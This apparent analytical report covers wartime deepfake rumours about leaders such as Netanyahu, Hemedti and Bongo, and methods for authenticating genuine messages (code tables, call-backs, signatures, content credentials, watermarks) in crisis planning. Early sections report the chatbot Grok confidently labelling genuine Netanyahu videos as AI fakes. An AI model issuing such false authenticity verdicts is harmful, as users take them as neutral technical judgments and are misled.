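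Fact-checkers quickly explained the illusion of a sixth finger. But Chowdhury's *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (2026) reports that on 13 March Grok, the chatbot built into the social media platform X, told a user who asked that the hand had six fingers and that this was a classic sign of AI. Some users treated this answer as a neutral technical verdict.

Netanyahu then posted a video of himself buying coffee near Jerusalem on 15 March, joking about his death and holding up both hands. Reuters matched the room to older pictures of the café and confirmed the date from photographs and videos that the café had posted. Tasnim still published an article calling the clip fake, according to a CoinDesk article on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC. Viewers asked why the coffee in his cup did not go down. Grok called the clip a deepfake, and one detection tool rated it "96.9 percent AI-generated",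 though other tools classified it as real.

The human rights group Witness passed the café clip to three independent teams of experts, who found it very likely authentic. Some of their tools flagged odd pixels around the cup, which the experts attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. A person with one free tool and no training could easily have taken the odd pixels as evidence of a fake.

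On 16 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself meeting people outdoors. A ring on his finger disappeared in some frames, probably because of video compression, and users labelled the clip a fake in X's crowd-written notes. The next day he appeared in a clip with Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador. Grok classified it as satirical AI content, according to NDTV, and Huckabee replied that he had been there. On 19 March Netanyahu held an in-person press conference with foreign reporters in Jerusalem and opened with "I am alive — and you are all witnesses", according to The Forward's *‘I’m alive!’: Netanyahu speaks in-person amid ongoing online rumors claiming he’s dead*. Some users still insisted that he was dead, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026), published four days later.

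The early clips were unlikely to convince determined doubters, because they came from the office the doubters accused of faking videos. Goebbels's announcers had a similar problem in 1945, when they denied false broadcasts on the same frequencies that carried them. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told Chowdhury that people began with a conclusion and looked for evidence to fit it. When someone disproved the claim about a sixth finger, they moved on to the coffee without reconsidering their conclusion.

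Posting more footage also gave doubters more to inspect. Suppose one second in every hundred of ordinary compressed video contains something that looks wrong. A one-minute clip would then have a 45% chance of containing at least one such flaw, and a three-minute clip an 84% chance. With thousands of people searching frame by frame, somebody was almost certain to find any flaw.

### How many people believed it

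The published numbers measure attention. Tuquero counted 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That total would include jokes, denials and repeated posts from the same accounts. The most-viewed post Tuquero describes, with 8.3 million views, presented an interrupted television interview with the American treasury secretary as proof of his death. *The AI wars* (2026), from the openly pro-Israel outlet All Israel News, claims in its headline that "millions continue to believe" the rumour, but cites no survey. It does cite Cyabra's count of views, but that covers everything the pro-Iranian accounts posted, not just this rumour.

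No published poll seems to have asked how many people thought Netanyahu was dead. The nearest substitute is a betting market. CoinDesk's *Polymarket’s 5-cent signal* reports that a Polymarket contract that paid out if he left office by 31 March traded at 4 to 5 cents on the dollar. Because the contract also covered resignation or removal, the price implies that bettors put the chance of his death below 5%. But unlike people sharing posts, bettors had a reason to check the rumour because they would lose money if they were wrong.

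Early in Sudan's war, the army's supporters claimed that Hemedti was dead and that videos of him were AI-generated or showed a double, a twin or even a humanoid robot. Well-known politicians endorsed the story, although tests with detection software did not support it. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later made a rare attempt to measure belief in such videos. It questioned 378 people who had seen one from after his supposed death, and found that 52.6% thought it was real, while 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure.

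Mohamed does not say how Beam Reports chose the survey's respondents, so the share nationwide could be quite different. A third of those surveyed said the news of his death had made them happy, which suggests that some doubted the videos because they wanted him dead. The survey also did not separate out his own fighters, whose doubts would have mattered most to the war.

The rumours clearly took up some of Netanyahu's time, but there is no public evidence that they changed any military operation or government policy. Governments could learn whether he was alive without watching a video. The American ambassador met him, and Chris Van Hollen, a senator on the Foreign Relations Committee and a fierce critic of Netanyahu, answered "No" when an interviewer asked whether he was dead.

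The rumours could have had a military use by drawing him into the open, since a leader who has to keep proving that he is alive is easier to find. On 15 March Iran's state news agency reported that the Revolutionary Guards had vowed to kill him if he was still alive. He visited the café the same day, and the café's posts revealed where he had been. Nothing indicates that Iran spread the story for that purpose, and he came to no harm.

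### Did suspicion cause a coup in Gabon?

Gabon in 2019 is the most cited example of how doubt about a genuine video can change events. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and spent the following months abroad. Around New Year his government released a video address in which he looked stiff and strange, and some critics called it a deepfake. On 7 January soldiers seized the state radio station and called for an uprising, which security forces ended within hours. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, writing for the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, says that widespread belief that the video was fake triggered the coup attempt and nearly brought down the regime, and that forensic tests later confirmed the video was real.

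The order of events fits the causal claim, but the claim is weak. Kelly Ondo Obiang, the officer who led the attempt, said on the radio that the address had reinforced doubts about the president's ability to do his job. Someone who thought the video was genuine could have made the same complaint, because the president was plainly unwell in it.

The soldiers had other reasons to attempt a coup in 2019. Bongo's family had ruled since 1967, opponents had disputed his narrow re-election in 2016, and his absence gave plotters an opening. Officers overthrew him in August 2023, immediately after another disputed election and without any dispute over a deepfake. The rest of the army did not join the 2019 attempt, so talk of a collapsing regime is exaggerated.

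A lively, natural address might still have deprived the plotters of their best argument, because it would have shown that Bongo was well. Even a perfectly authenticated video of a sick man would not have helped him much. The evidence supports the modest claim that rumours of a fake added to existing doubts about who was governing. Anyone using Gabon to predict the effect of a deepfake scare in a stable country, or in a nuclear-armed one as Fecteau does, is relying on a single case with several better explanations.

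### Doubt as a weapon

General doubt has the same effect on a military target as ambiguity-increasing deception. A soldier who suspects every order waits for confirmation, and a family that suspects every evacuation warning stays at home. The British sought this effect in March 1945, when they used hijacked frequencies to tell Germans not to trust instructions received by phone. AI has made the method easier, since the attacker often doesn't need to produce a fake. Tasnim needed only an article to dispute the café video. By late August Marchl and colleagues had identified 151 false claims about the war with Iran, and a growing theme among them was the false allegation that genuine reporting was AI-made.

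General distrust also makes people doubt the attacker's fakes, but it can weaken genuine messages more. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 9,000 would normally obey a genuine evacuation order and 500 would obey a fake one. If general suspicion stops one in five of each group from leaving, the genuine order moves 7,200 people and the fake moves 400. That means 1,800 fewer people obey the genuine order and only 100 fewer leave needlessly, because far more people would have believed the genuine order than the fake.

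Suspicion is more useful if the fakes are convincing or frequent. If a fake order were as convincing as a real one, suspicion would prevent 1,800 needless departures for each fake, and the same number of necessary ones for each genuine order. The attacker could also send many more fakes than the government sends real orders, though people would probably learn to ignore the repeats. Ignoring a real order and obeying a fake one may also do different amounts of harm. A family that stays during a bombardment may die, while one that leaves needlessly mostly loses a few days. For a unit holding a bridge, leaving on a false order is likely to be the worse mistake.

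On these assumptions, doubt usually hurts the defender more, because a government fighting on its own territory has to tell civilians where to shelter, when to leave and whom to obey. The attacker mostly gains when civilians do nothing. Soldiers are easier to protect from doubt than civilians, because an army can set up its own ways to check orders. The roles can also reverse within a war. When hackers broadcast the false Putin address in June 2023, Russia had to reassure people in its own border regions.

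But attackers also sometimes need people to believe them. Fecteau points out that the United States ruled out a missile strike on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011 partly because his followers could have denied his death. In the future, he argues, a group could use AI to fake videos of a dead leader, so that killing him would no longer break its morale. The Taliban did something similar with text, hiding the death of their founder, Mullah Omar, for about two years and publishing a holiday message in his name as late as July 2015. Soldiers who distrust every message will also distrust an enemy army's offer of safe passage if they surrender.

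Using fakes makes this problem worse. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that an Israeli-backed campaign had earlier used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Months later, Netanyahu was trying to convince people that he was not AI-generated. The campaign probably did not cause the rumours about him, but it gave doubters a real example of Israeli-backed fakes to point to.

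Iran weakened its own evidence in a similar way. After a deadly strike on a school in the city of Minab on 28 February, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack that, according to Chopra, was very likely AI-generated. Children did die in the strike, but anyone who wanted to deny it could cite the picture. Iran could have avoided this by posting a real one.

Once both sides want to stop fighting, general doubt about messages helps neither. A ceasefire then depends on soldiers laying down their arms when ordered, after they have spent the war learning to ignore unexpected orders. If a few units keep shooting, that can give the other side a reason to resume fighting.

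## Authentication: proving that a message is real

Soldiers who have learned to doubt unexpected orders need a way to recognise a genuine ceasefire order. Authentication is any procedure that lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. Its large advantage over spotting fakes by eye or ear is that the real sender can help. Since nobody can make forgers label their fakes, a ministry can instead attach something to its own messages that a forger cannot easily copy.

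Proving that a message is real is therefore different from proving that one is fake. Codes and signatures are good for confirming real messages. But a missing code or signature proves that a message is fake only if the real sender always includes one, and senders will sometimes leave them out in a war.

### Challenge and reply

Military radio operators identify each other with a secret table that both stations hold. In the example in *Authentication Table*, from American army training material, one operator reads out "Charlie Xray", and the other looks up those letters and answers "India". An impostor without the table has about a 1 in 26 chance of guessing the right letter, and about a 1 in 676 chance of guessing correctly both times if the operator asks twice.

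Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *Radio Operator's Handbook*, the station that receives the call makes the first challenge. Otherwise an enemy could call, issue a challenge, and use the correct answer on another radio net. The caller may then challenge back with different letters, since a correct answer authenticates only the station that gives it.

Operators challenge again after a wrong answer, a request to stand by or an unusual delay, since any of these may mean that an impostor is looking for the correct reply. American training allows 15 seconds for a reply. In Operation Jaque, the guerrillas gave the impostor, the Colombian army, up to a day.

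Honest operators also fail the challenge when they misread the table or hold the wrong one, so a single wrong answer is only weak evidence of an enemy. The handbook tells the challenger to find out what went wrong and try again.

When the recipients cannot reply, for instance under radio silence, the sender instead reads out an unused pair of letters from a table. This is weaker because a suspicious recipient cannot ask for another pair.

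A correct reply shows that somebody with access to the current table is answering. An enemy can defeat the method by capturing a table, or by sitting between the two stations and passing questions along, as the Colombians did. The reply also has no connection with the order that follows it, so "India" would be the right answer whether the order was "hold the bridge" or "blow it up".

### Calling back

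An out-of-band check, such as phoning the supposed sender on a known number, needs no special equipment. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes people who have posed as senior American officials since at least 2023. They usually start with a text on a subject the recipient knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted app. Some ask about trade and security policy, and others offer a meeting with the president.

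The FBI advises recipients to find the purported sender's phone number independently of the message and call it. If a known contact writes from a new number or app, the FBI recommends confirming the change through the old one. It also suggests agreeing on a secret word with family members. It lists visible flaws to look for, such as distorted hands, but concedes that AI-made content is often difficult to identify.

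Calling back can confirm a true message or expose a false one, because the real general can deny sending it. It fails if the enemy also controls the second route. Some of the impostors ask for an authentication code that lets them copy the victim's contact list, and a login code can give them the whole account. Anyone who then checks a message by writing to that account will reach the impostor. Calling back also fails if the general is asleep, dead or out of reach, or if so many people call that the lines jam, as the British hoped would happen in 1945.

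Rank also makes people reluctant to check. A lieutenant may not want to tell a general that he doubts the general's voice is real. If regulations require a call back for every such order, the general has no reason to take offence.

Sometimes a rule about which channels an organisation uses can replace the call. In July 2026 the FBI warned about AI-generated videos in which one of its senior leaders appeared to direct fraud victims to a copy of its complaints website. The FBI's complaints centre has no social media accounts and never contacts individuals directly, so people who know this can reject such an approach without studying the video.

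### Digital signatures

A digital signature ties the proof to the exact message. The sender's software runs the message through a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short number. Changing a single bit of the message gives a different number. The software then combines this number with a private key, which only the sender holds, to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the sender publishes.

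As a toy example, suppose the hash of an order is 4, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both keys use the number 33.

- The sender raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature.
- The recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4. This matches the hash of the order, so the signature is good.
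- If an enemy changes the order so that its hash is 5, the signature still gives 4, and the check fails.

In this example, an enemy could work out the private key because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real systems of this kind use numbers more than 600 digits long, which no publicly known method can factor in a useful time. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, notes that public-key cryptography also protects online banking.

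A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the contents are true or that an order is new. An enemy could resend last month's genuine order to withdraw and the signature would still match, so the signed text needs a date and a serial number.

The recipient also needs the right public key, since an enemy could publish its own key and call it the president's. An army can hand out keys in person before a unit deploys. The public has to rely on a certificate, in which some organisation vouches that a key belongs to its named owner.

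### What a missing mark proves

The officer in the earlier example had a video ordering a withdrawal, and the odds that it was genuine were 1 to 10, because there were 100 genuine orders and 1,000 perfect-looking fakes. Suppose every genuine order now carries a mark, such as a signature, and the enemy manages to copy it on 1 fake in 1,000, perhaps by stealing a key. Then 100 genuine orders and 1 fake carry the mark, so the odds that a marked order is genuine are 100 to 1. An order without the mark is certainly fake, because every genuine order has it.

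Suppose instead that a tenth of the genuine orders go out unmarked, because a device has failed or a clerk forgot. Among marked orders there are 90 genuine ones to 1 fake, which is nearly as good as before. Among unmarked orders there are 10 genuine ones and 999 fakes, or about 1 to 100. If half go out unmarked, the odds are 50 to 1 with the mark and about 1 to 20 without it. In general:

odds after a missing mark = odds before × (share of genuine messages without the mark ÷ share of fakes without it)

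An officer who already thinks an order is probably fake will refuse it either way. A missing mark matters more for plausible messages, such as the routine supply order that started at 20 to 1 odds of being real.

| Genuine messages sent unmarked | Surprising order (1 to 10), mark present | Surprising order, mark missing | Routine order (20 to 1), mark missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 to 1 | Certainly fake | Certainly fake |
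| 1 in 10 | 90 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 2 to 1 |
| Half | 50 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 10 to 1 |
| 99 in 100 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 20 to 1 |

Even if only a tenth of genuine messages go out unmarked, a routine order without a mark is more likely to be real than fake. Gaps in marking therefore quickly make a missing mark useless as proof that a message is fake, though they barely weaken a mark as proof that a message is real.

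Official advice on missing marks is inconsistent, and the table helps explain why. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), from the coalition that writes the main standard for marking media, advises treating files with missing marks cautiously. The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), which the American National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, says that a missing mark should not automatically make media less trustworthy. The NSA is right about internet pictures in general, since most carry no mark, but C2PA's advice is too mild for an office that signs everything. The NSA notes that consistently signing one's media makes it harder for others to pass off a fake.

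An average can also mislead, because genuine messages are most likely to lack authentication marks in an emergency. An office that signs 99% of its videos in peacetime might sign only half of them in the first hours of an invasion, when staff are moving between shelters and filming on whatever phone is charged. Zelensky recorded some of his most important messages in the street, and an army that treated unsigned videos as forgeries might have rejected them.

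### Provenance credentials

Provenance credentials apply signatures to photographs, video and sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard, known publicly as Content Credentials. When someone creates a file with a camera or program that supports the standard, the tool records when it made the file and whether it used AI, signs that record and embeds it in the file. Tools used later can add a record of their edits. If anyone alters the file outside this system, the signature no longer matches.

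A viewer who checks a file can get one of three main results. "Trusted" means that the record is intact and the signer is on C2PA's approved list. "Valid" means only that the record is intact, so an enemy can get this result by signing a fake with his own key. The third is that the file has no credentials.

IPTC explains that, under the current rules, the approved signers are tools, such as a camera or an editing program. A separate signature, added under a related standard, identifies the publisher. A "trusted" credential on a president's speech may therefore show only that approved software handled the file. A viewer who wants to know whether the speech came from the president's office has to look for the office's own signature.

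Credentials also don't show whether the scene was real. A signing camera pointed at a screen playing a fake will correctly record that it took a picture. According to the online encyclopedia article *Content Credentials*, some Nikon cameras also had a flaw that let people combine other images with authentic photos and still get a valid signature, and Nikon revoked the certificates.

Another reason for news organisations not to pass on a file's full history is that it may reveal where a source was standing. Until tools can reliably remove such details, IPTC advises publishers to delete the existing credentials and then sign the file. This protects the source, but the audience then has to trust the publisher about everything that happened to the file before publication.

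Credentials are also easy to lose, because screenshots and many websites remove them. LinkedIn shows an icon on pictures with credentials but strips the data from the copy it displays, so users cannot check it themselves. C2PA therefore combines the embedded record with two ways of finding it if it is lost. A fingerprint is a number computed from the picture, which software can look up in a registry, and a watermark is an identifier hidden in the picture.

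### Watermarks and detection software

AI companies also use watermarks to label what their systems produce. Google's SynthID hides one in images generated by its Gemini model, and OpenAI has announced that it will use SynthID too. To illustrate a simple scheme with invented numbers, suppose the generator makes 1,000 chosen spots very slightly lighter or darker in a secret pattern. An ordinary picture would match the pattern at about 500 spots by chance, and almost never at more than 600. A marked picture might match at 900, or at 700 after compression. A detector that flags anything above 600 would therefore miss a marked picture that someone had edited heavily enough to fall below that. IPTC warns that all such systems sometimes miss marked pictures and sometimes flag unmarked ones.

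A watermark's pattern has to stay secret, because people who know the pattern can remove the watermark. This is why most watermarking systems are commercial products. Adobe has published its TrustMark system openly, so TrustMark protects only against accidental loss.

An AI generator's watermark helps prove that a message is fake, but a missing watermark is almost no evidence that a message is genuine, because a forger can choose a generator that adds none. Suppose 1 fake in 5 carries a watermark because its maker used a commercial service, and the detector wrongly finds one in 1 genuine video in 1,000. Finding a watermark then divides the odds that a video is genuine by 200, which would turn odds of 20 to 1 in favor into 10 to 1 against. Finding none would only improve odds of 10 to 1 against to about 8 to 1 against.

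C2PA cautions that people can sometimes fake watermarks as well as remove them. A propagandist who added an AI watermark to a real video of a leader would give doubters much more convincing evidence that it was fake than a visual oddity such as a sixth finger.

An analyst can run AI-detection software on any clip, because it needs no cooperation from the sender or the forger. The NSA calls detection a cat-and-mouse game that will continue as the technology changes. A detector's result is also weak evidence on its own. A result from Müller and Choong's voice detector changes the odds by a factor of about 17. If it labeled the routine supply order fake, the odds that the order was real would fall from 20 to 1 to slightly better than even. A newsroom with thousands of clips can still use such software to decide which ones to examine first.

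| Method | What a pass shows | What a failure or missing mark shows | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge and reply | Someone has the current table | Little after one try, more after several | Captured table, enemy relaying the answers |
| Calling back | The known person confirms the message | Message is probably fake if the person denies it | Sender unreachable, second route also compromised |
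| Digital signature | The key holder signed exactly this text | Altered or wrong key if it fails, little if it is absent | Stolen key, old orders sent again |
| Provenance credential | Which tool, and sometimes which publisher, handled the file | Very little, since most media have none | Websites strip it, cameras can have flaws |
| AI watermark found | A known generator probably made or edited the file | Almost nothing | Removal, imitation, generators without one |
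| Detection software | Modest evidence either way | Modest evidence either way | New generators, compressed copies |

### Stolen keys and captured leaders

If the enemy steals a signing key, signatures are worse than useless until someone notices the theft. The enemy can sign every fake, so a signature no longer separates real messages from fake ones. The odds that the surprising order is real fall back to 1 to 10, but its recipients still think they are 100 to 1.

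Hacking an official account has much the same effect. Requiring a person to sign each statement with a private key kept on a separate device would stop hackers who have only staff passwords, as at the Qatar News Agency. But C2PA advises buyers to look for tools that apply credentials automatically. This keeps statements from going out unmarked, but a hacker who gets into the publishing system may then get the signature as well.

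If automatic signing marks every genuine order but lets the enemy mark 1 fake in 50, the odds that a marked withdrawal order is genuine are only 5 to 1, compared with 90 to 1 when staff signed by hand and forgot a tenth of the time. A sensible compromise is probably to sign routine messages automatically and require a second person's key for the few irreversible orders. American missile crews already work on the same two-person principle.

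Authentication is harder when a leader has been captured, because the voice, face and signature may all be genuine. Every method above would authenticate a surrender statement that a president read at gunpoint. A leader can agree with close staff on a harmless-sounding phrase that means "I am being forced", but this only works if few people know the phrase and they keep it secret, and captors may expect one. For the public, the best evidence that a leader is free is an unscripted appearance before people who do not work for him, such as Netanyahu's press conference with foreign reporters.

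### Distrust and lost connections

People who see a credential on a message must still decide whether to trust whoever vouches for it. Wihbey (2025), in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, argues that a certificate is meaningless if citizens distrust the certifier, misunderstand the technology or no longer care whether something is authentic. A signature from Netanyahu's office would have done little to convince people who thought the office was hiding his death.

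C2PA's steering committee consists mostly of large American technology companies, along with the BBC, Sony and the French advertising group Publicis, so viewers in Tehran or Moscow have reason to doubt its list of approved signers. IPTC points to a study of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in which provenance labels increased trust in digital news platforms, but none of those countries was under attack or hearing from an enemy. A hostile audience should be easier to convince if several organisations that dislike each other each sign their own footage of the same event, because doubters would then have to believe that all of them were lying.

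When bombardment cuts power or networks, the most convenient public methods are the most likely to fail. Paper code tables need only a working radio. A phone or laptop can check a signature offline if it already holds the public key, and the NSA notes that credentials can work this way if someone copies the certificates into a closed network beforehand. But an offline device will not learn if a key is stolen after it loses its connection. Looking up a lost credential by its watermark or fingerprint usually requires an online registry, and calling back requires a working phone line.

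### Who uses credentials in 2026

Many organisations now attach credentials, but few people see them. In February C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard. Its testing programme, which checks whether products follow the standard securely, started in June 2025 and had passed only 54 products from 31 companies by mid-May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

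The Pentagon displays credentials on DVIDS, its public photo and video site. Neither C2PA's guide nor IPTC's list of current users mentions the office of a president or prime minister, although these are the leaders forgers most want to impersonate.

France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast, and the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC attach credentials to some of their material. The standard now covers live streams, but as of July 2026 IPTC knew of no broadcaster using it for them, so a leader's live address, which may be the message most worth protecting, still goes out without credentials.

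The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, says in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that Google's Pixel 10 phone put the technology in "the hands of millions of people". Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds credentials to images its owner has edited with AI. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that support the standard, mostly expensive models for professionals. Camera makers were still in "wait and see" mode in June 2025 and looking to news publishers to move first, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025).

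TikTok reads credentials when users upload files and automatically labels AI-generated material. It joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). YouTube uses credentials to show that a camera captured a clip. Elsewhere, according to IPTC, people generally see no credentials unless they install a browser extension or upload the file to a checking site.

Official guidance is ahead of practice. In 2023 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA advised organisations to rehearse their responses to deepfakes, train their staff, and consider marking media, especially media of high-level officials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Agencies Push for Digital Trust Amid AI Era* describes a report by the British and Canadian cybersecurity agencies on proving where public information comes from.

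### What checking costs: Operation Greif

In December 1944, during the Ardennes offensive, German soldiers in American uniforms slipped behind American lines in an operation called Greif. Its commander, Otto Skorzeny, had found only ten volunteers who spoke fluent English and a few dozen more who could hold a simple conversation, according to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Greif*. About 36 men got through in small teams. One team posed as traffic police at a junction and sent a regiment the wrong way.

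The passwords exposed only some infiltrators. On 18 December military police caught three who did not know the password. The next evening, near Liège, the men in another jeep gave the correct one, but soldiers searched the jeep anyway because its American markings were fresh and badly painted. They found explosives and German weapons, according to the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence's *Interrogation Uncovers Rumored Assassination Plot (19 DEC 1944)* (2025).

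Prisoners repeated a rumour that Skorzeny planned to kill General Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander. Eisenhower had to move closer to his headquarters under heavy guard, and the Army reportedly set up 43 roadblocks in and around Paris. The tighter security lasted until 29 December. Skorzeny always denied that there was a plot.

At the front, sentries made up their own tests. They stopped General Omar Bradley three times. One asked him for the capital of Illinois and wrongly insisted that it was Chicago when Bradley said Springfield. Another let him through even though he could not name the film star Betty Grable's husband. Other soldiers arrested General Bruce Clarke, who was directing the defence of St. Vith, because he put the Chicago Cubs in the wrong baseball league. Field Marshal Montgomery spent hours at a checkpoint. On 20 December a patrol killed two American soldiers it had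 taken for Germans.

The museum says that fear of assassins kept Eisenhower and Bradley in their headquarters and significantly hindered their response to the offensive. Bradley's three encounters with sentries suggest that he still travelled, and none of the delays changed the outcome of the battle. But the 36 men had a remarkable effect for such a small group, and most of it came after the Americans had discovered the ruse.

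Such broad checks were bound to stop mostly Americans. Suppose 90% of infiltrators and only 2% of genuine soldiers fail a baseball question. If sentries asked it of half a million men, they would catch about 32 of the 36 Germans but also stop roughly 10,000 Americans, more than 300 for every German. A question about film stars is also a poor test because nobody agreed on it beforehand, so a genuine general can fail it and a well-read spy can pass.

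A radio challenge, by contrast, takes seconds because both operators have prepared for it. The Marine handbook requires operators to use one only in certain cases, including when they suspect an impostor, make initial contact, impose radio silence, call for artillery fire or order a unit to move. A similar rule for roadside orders would have covered the false traffic police, who were telling a regiment where to go, but not most of the drivers whom the sentries stopped.

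## Planning crisis communications against impersonation

A code or a call-back rule helps only if someone has already decided who uses it, for which messages, and what to do if nobody answers. A government therefore needs a plan for the time before a fake appears, the first hour afterwards and the days that follow. Official frameworks are also organised in stages. The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Cognitive Warfare* gives NATO's sequence as understand, prevent, mitigate and recover, and UK Government Communications' *RESIST 3* takes British officials through six steps, from recognising a false message to tracking whether the response worked. Both cover false information in general, so a plan against a faked leader needs more specific steps. Experiments support some of these steps and past cases support others. The rest depend on judgement, since nobody seems to have tested a whole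 plan of this kind in wartime.

### Before a crisis

Planners should begin by listing the few forged messages that would do the most harm. The list has to be specific because prebunking depends on anticipating the enemy's tactics and often works poorly against other kinds of falsehood, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes in a review of earlier research. Five messages probably belong on any wartime list.

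| Forged message | Can the government call it false in advance? | What to tell people instead, or as well |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Yes, if it is sure it will never surrender | Any such claim is false |
| Ceasefire | No, a real one may come | Soldiers stop firing only when their own commander confirms it |
| Evacuation | No | Which stations, sirens and officials carry genuine orders |
| Mobilisation | No | Call-up papers come by a named route |
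| Leader's death | No | Who takes over, and that existing orders stand |

Sweden has long had a notice telling the public that any call to stop resisting is false. It revived the notice in a 2018 brochure, in wording that ICDS (2018), an Estonian research institute, calls "vintage Cold War discourse". Taiwan has adopted a similar notice, which says that if the island is invaded, any claim that its government has surrendered or that the nation has been defeated is false. *In Case of Crisis*, a presentation by Lin, a senior official of Taiwan's National Security Council, sets the two notices side by side. In November 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry was preparing to send the guide containing its notice to more than 9.8 million mailboxes, Rai (2025) reported. The defence minister said a printed copy would reach old people in rural areas and anyone without digital tools, according to the Inquirer's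 *Taiwan issues 'crisis' guide on preparing for Chinese attack*.

With such a notice, readers don't have to judge whether a video looks real. Its effect is unproven. Ukraine issued a warning in March 2022 before a fake that failed, but the fake had other weaknesses that could explain its failure. A notice also constrains the government. If a cabinet later accepted terms to save lives, soldiers following its earlier instructions might mistake an honest ceasefire for a disguised surrender. This is a reason to explain in the same leaflet how a real ceasefire would be announced to them.

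The government should also publish where genuine versions of these messages will appear, including at least one place that works without the internet. It can then warn the public. In 2022 Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, made a deepfake of herself to show people what was coming and urge them to verify before forwarding, Tang told the magazine D+C. General warnings have done poorly in experiments, so the instruction to verify is probably the useful part of that lesson.

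Allies need an agreed way to check a surprising message, and a second chat app is a bad choice. *Russia Targets Officials' Messaging Accounts Across Ukraine, Europe, and US* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that Russian intelligence services have used phishing and fake support messages to target these accounts. A fixed line between duty officers, with a code table in a safe at each end, is much harder to take over. Enemies need a line too, because a forged threat or ceasefire affects both sides. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text rather than voice, and operators tested it every hour. India and Pakistan agreed to their May 2025 ceasefire in a call between their directors of military operations, who already had a hotline.

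Finally, the plan should name who may deny a fake if the leader is asleep, travelling or dead. It should also include a prewritten denial, a need shown by Hawaii's slow correction of a false missile alert in 2018. Tanna Krewson and Peter Clarke, who helped to write NATO's concept and doctrine in this field, make a similar case for standing authority in Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026). They note that NATO's governing council does not meet to approve each interception of an aircraft over the Baltic.

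Planners have to judge how much authority to delegate, because a deputy who can cancel a faked order from the minister could also cancel a real one, by mistake or in a coup. One safeguard is to let the deputy say only that the ministry has no record of the order and that units must hold until they hear from their own commanders. The plan should list deputies by post rather than by name, in order of succession, so that someone can still respond if an official resigns or is killed.

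### The first hour

Anyone who receives a surprising order should delay the part that can't be undone, even if the order is probably genuine. Suppose that abandoning a position on a false order does 100 units of harm, and that leaving ten minutes late on a real one does 5. Checking is worthwhile whenever

chance of a fake > harm from delay ÷ (harm from delay + harm from wrongly obeying)

which here is 5 ÷ 105, or about 5%. An officer who is 90% sure that the order is real should therefore still check. For a family told to go down to the cellar, the figures are roughly reversed. Delay could kill them and a needless hour underground costs little, so they should go first and check afterwards unless they are about 95% sure that the warning is fake. An instruction to take to the roads is different again, because a false one can put people under fire or in their own army's way, as the British hoped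 in 1945.

Any check on a message should go through a channel that the message did not use or suggest. For fakes that appear during an operation, Byman and colleagues recommend checking against information from a separate source, such as a verification code.

The denial has to reach the people who heard the fake, which usually means using the same medium and sometimes others as well. *Locating Debunkers for Rumor Mitigation in Directed Networks* (2026) points out that in social networks, the most prominent individuals don't necessarily have the widest combined reach. Suppose 10,000 people in a district hear a fake on the radio, and a denial on the same station might reach 7,000 of them. A second station with much the same listeners might reach another 300, while loudspeaker vans in two villages without power might reach another 1,500. The vans are the better choice, although the second station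 has the bigger audience.

The ministry should brief commanders, allies and broadcasters separately, because each has a different decision to make. A commander needs an order, an ally needs to know whether the government's policy has changed, and an editor needs to know whether to air the clip. In our judgement, a single press release for all three would probably serve commanders and allies badly.

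Taiwan has the best-known deadline. Tang told the Committee to Protect Journalists (2019) that each ministry had a team that must produce an equally or more convincing account within 60 minutes of detecting a disinformation campaign. The government tried to act early because it had noticed that campaigns often tested variants of a message before one spread widely. Under another version of the rule, the "triple-two principle", ministries published two pictures within two hours, each with fewer than 200 characters of text, and made them funny (Tang called it "humor over rumor"). Tang told D+C that an answer within an hour still works like prebunking and that a later one has little effect. The claim about answers within an hour is plausible, since most people will not yet have seen the rumour. But the market hoaxes of 2013 and 2023 suggest that the effect of an answer does not drop sharply at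 60 minutes. An hour is also far too long for troops. In the earlier example of 100 squads that begin to leave on a false order, about 47 would have gone by then.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical war, a country is defending a river with three battalions on the far bank and one bridge behind them. Shelling has knocked out most mobile masts in the district, and about one phone in five still works. A battalion's duty officer gets a call from someone with the defence minister's voice, who says that the enemy has broken through, that normal communications are down, and that the battalion must cross back at once and destroy the bridge. The failing network makes the call more dangerous because it explains why a minister would ring a battalion and makes the officer less likely to ring back.

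| Minute | What happens under the plan | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The officer writes down the order, says he will confirm it and hangs up | The rule covers every withdrawal, so he accuses nobody |
| 2 | He calls brigade headquarters by military radio and challenges the operator. Brigade has no such order | The radio does not need mobile masts |
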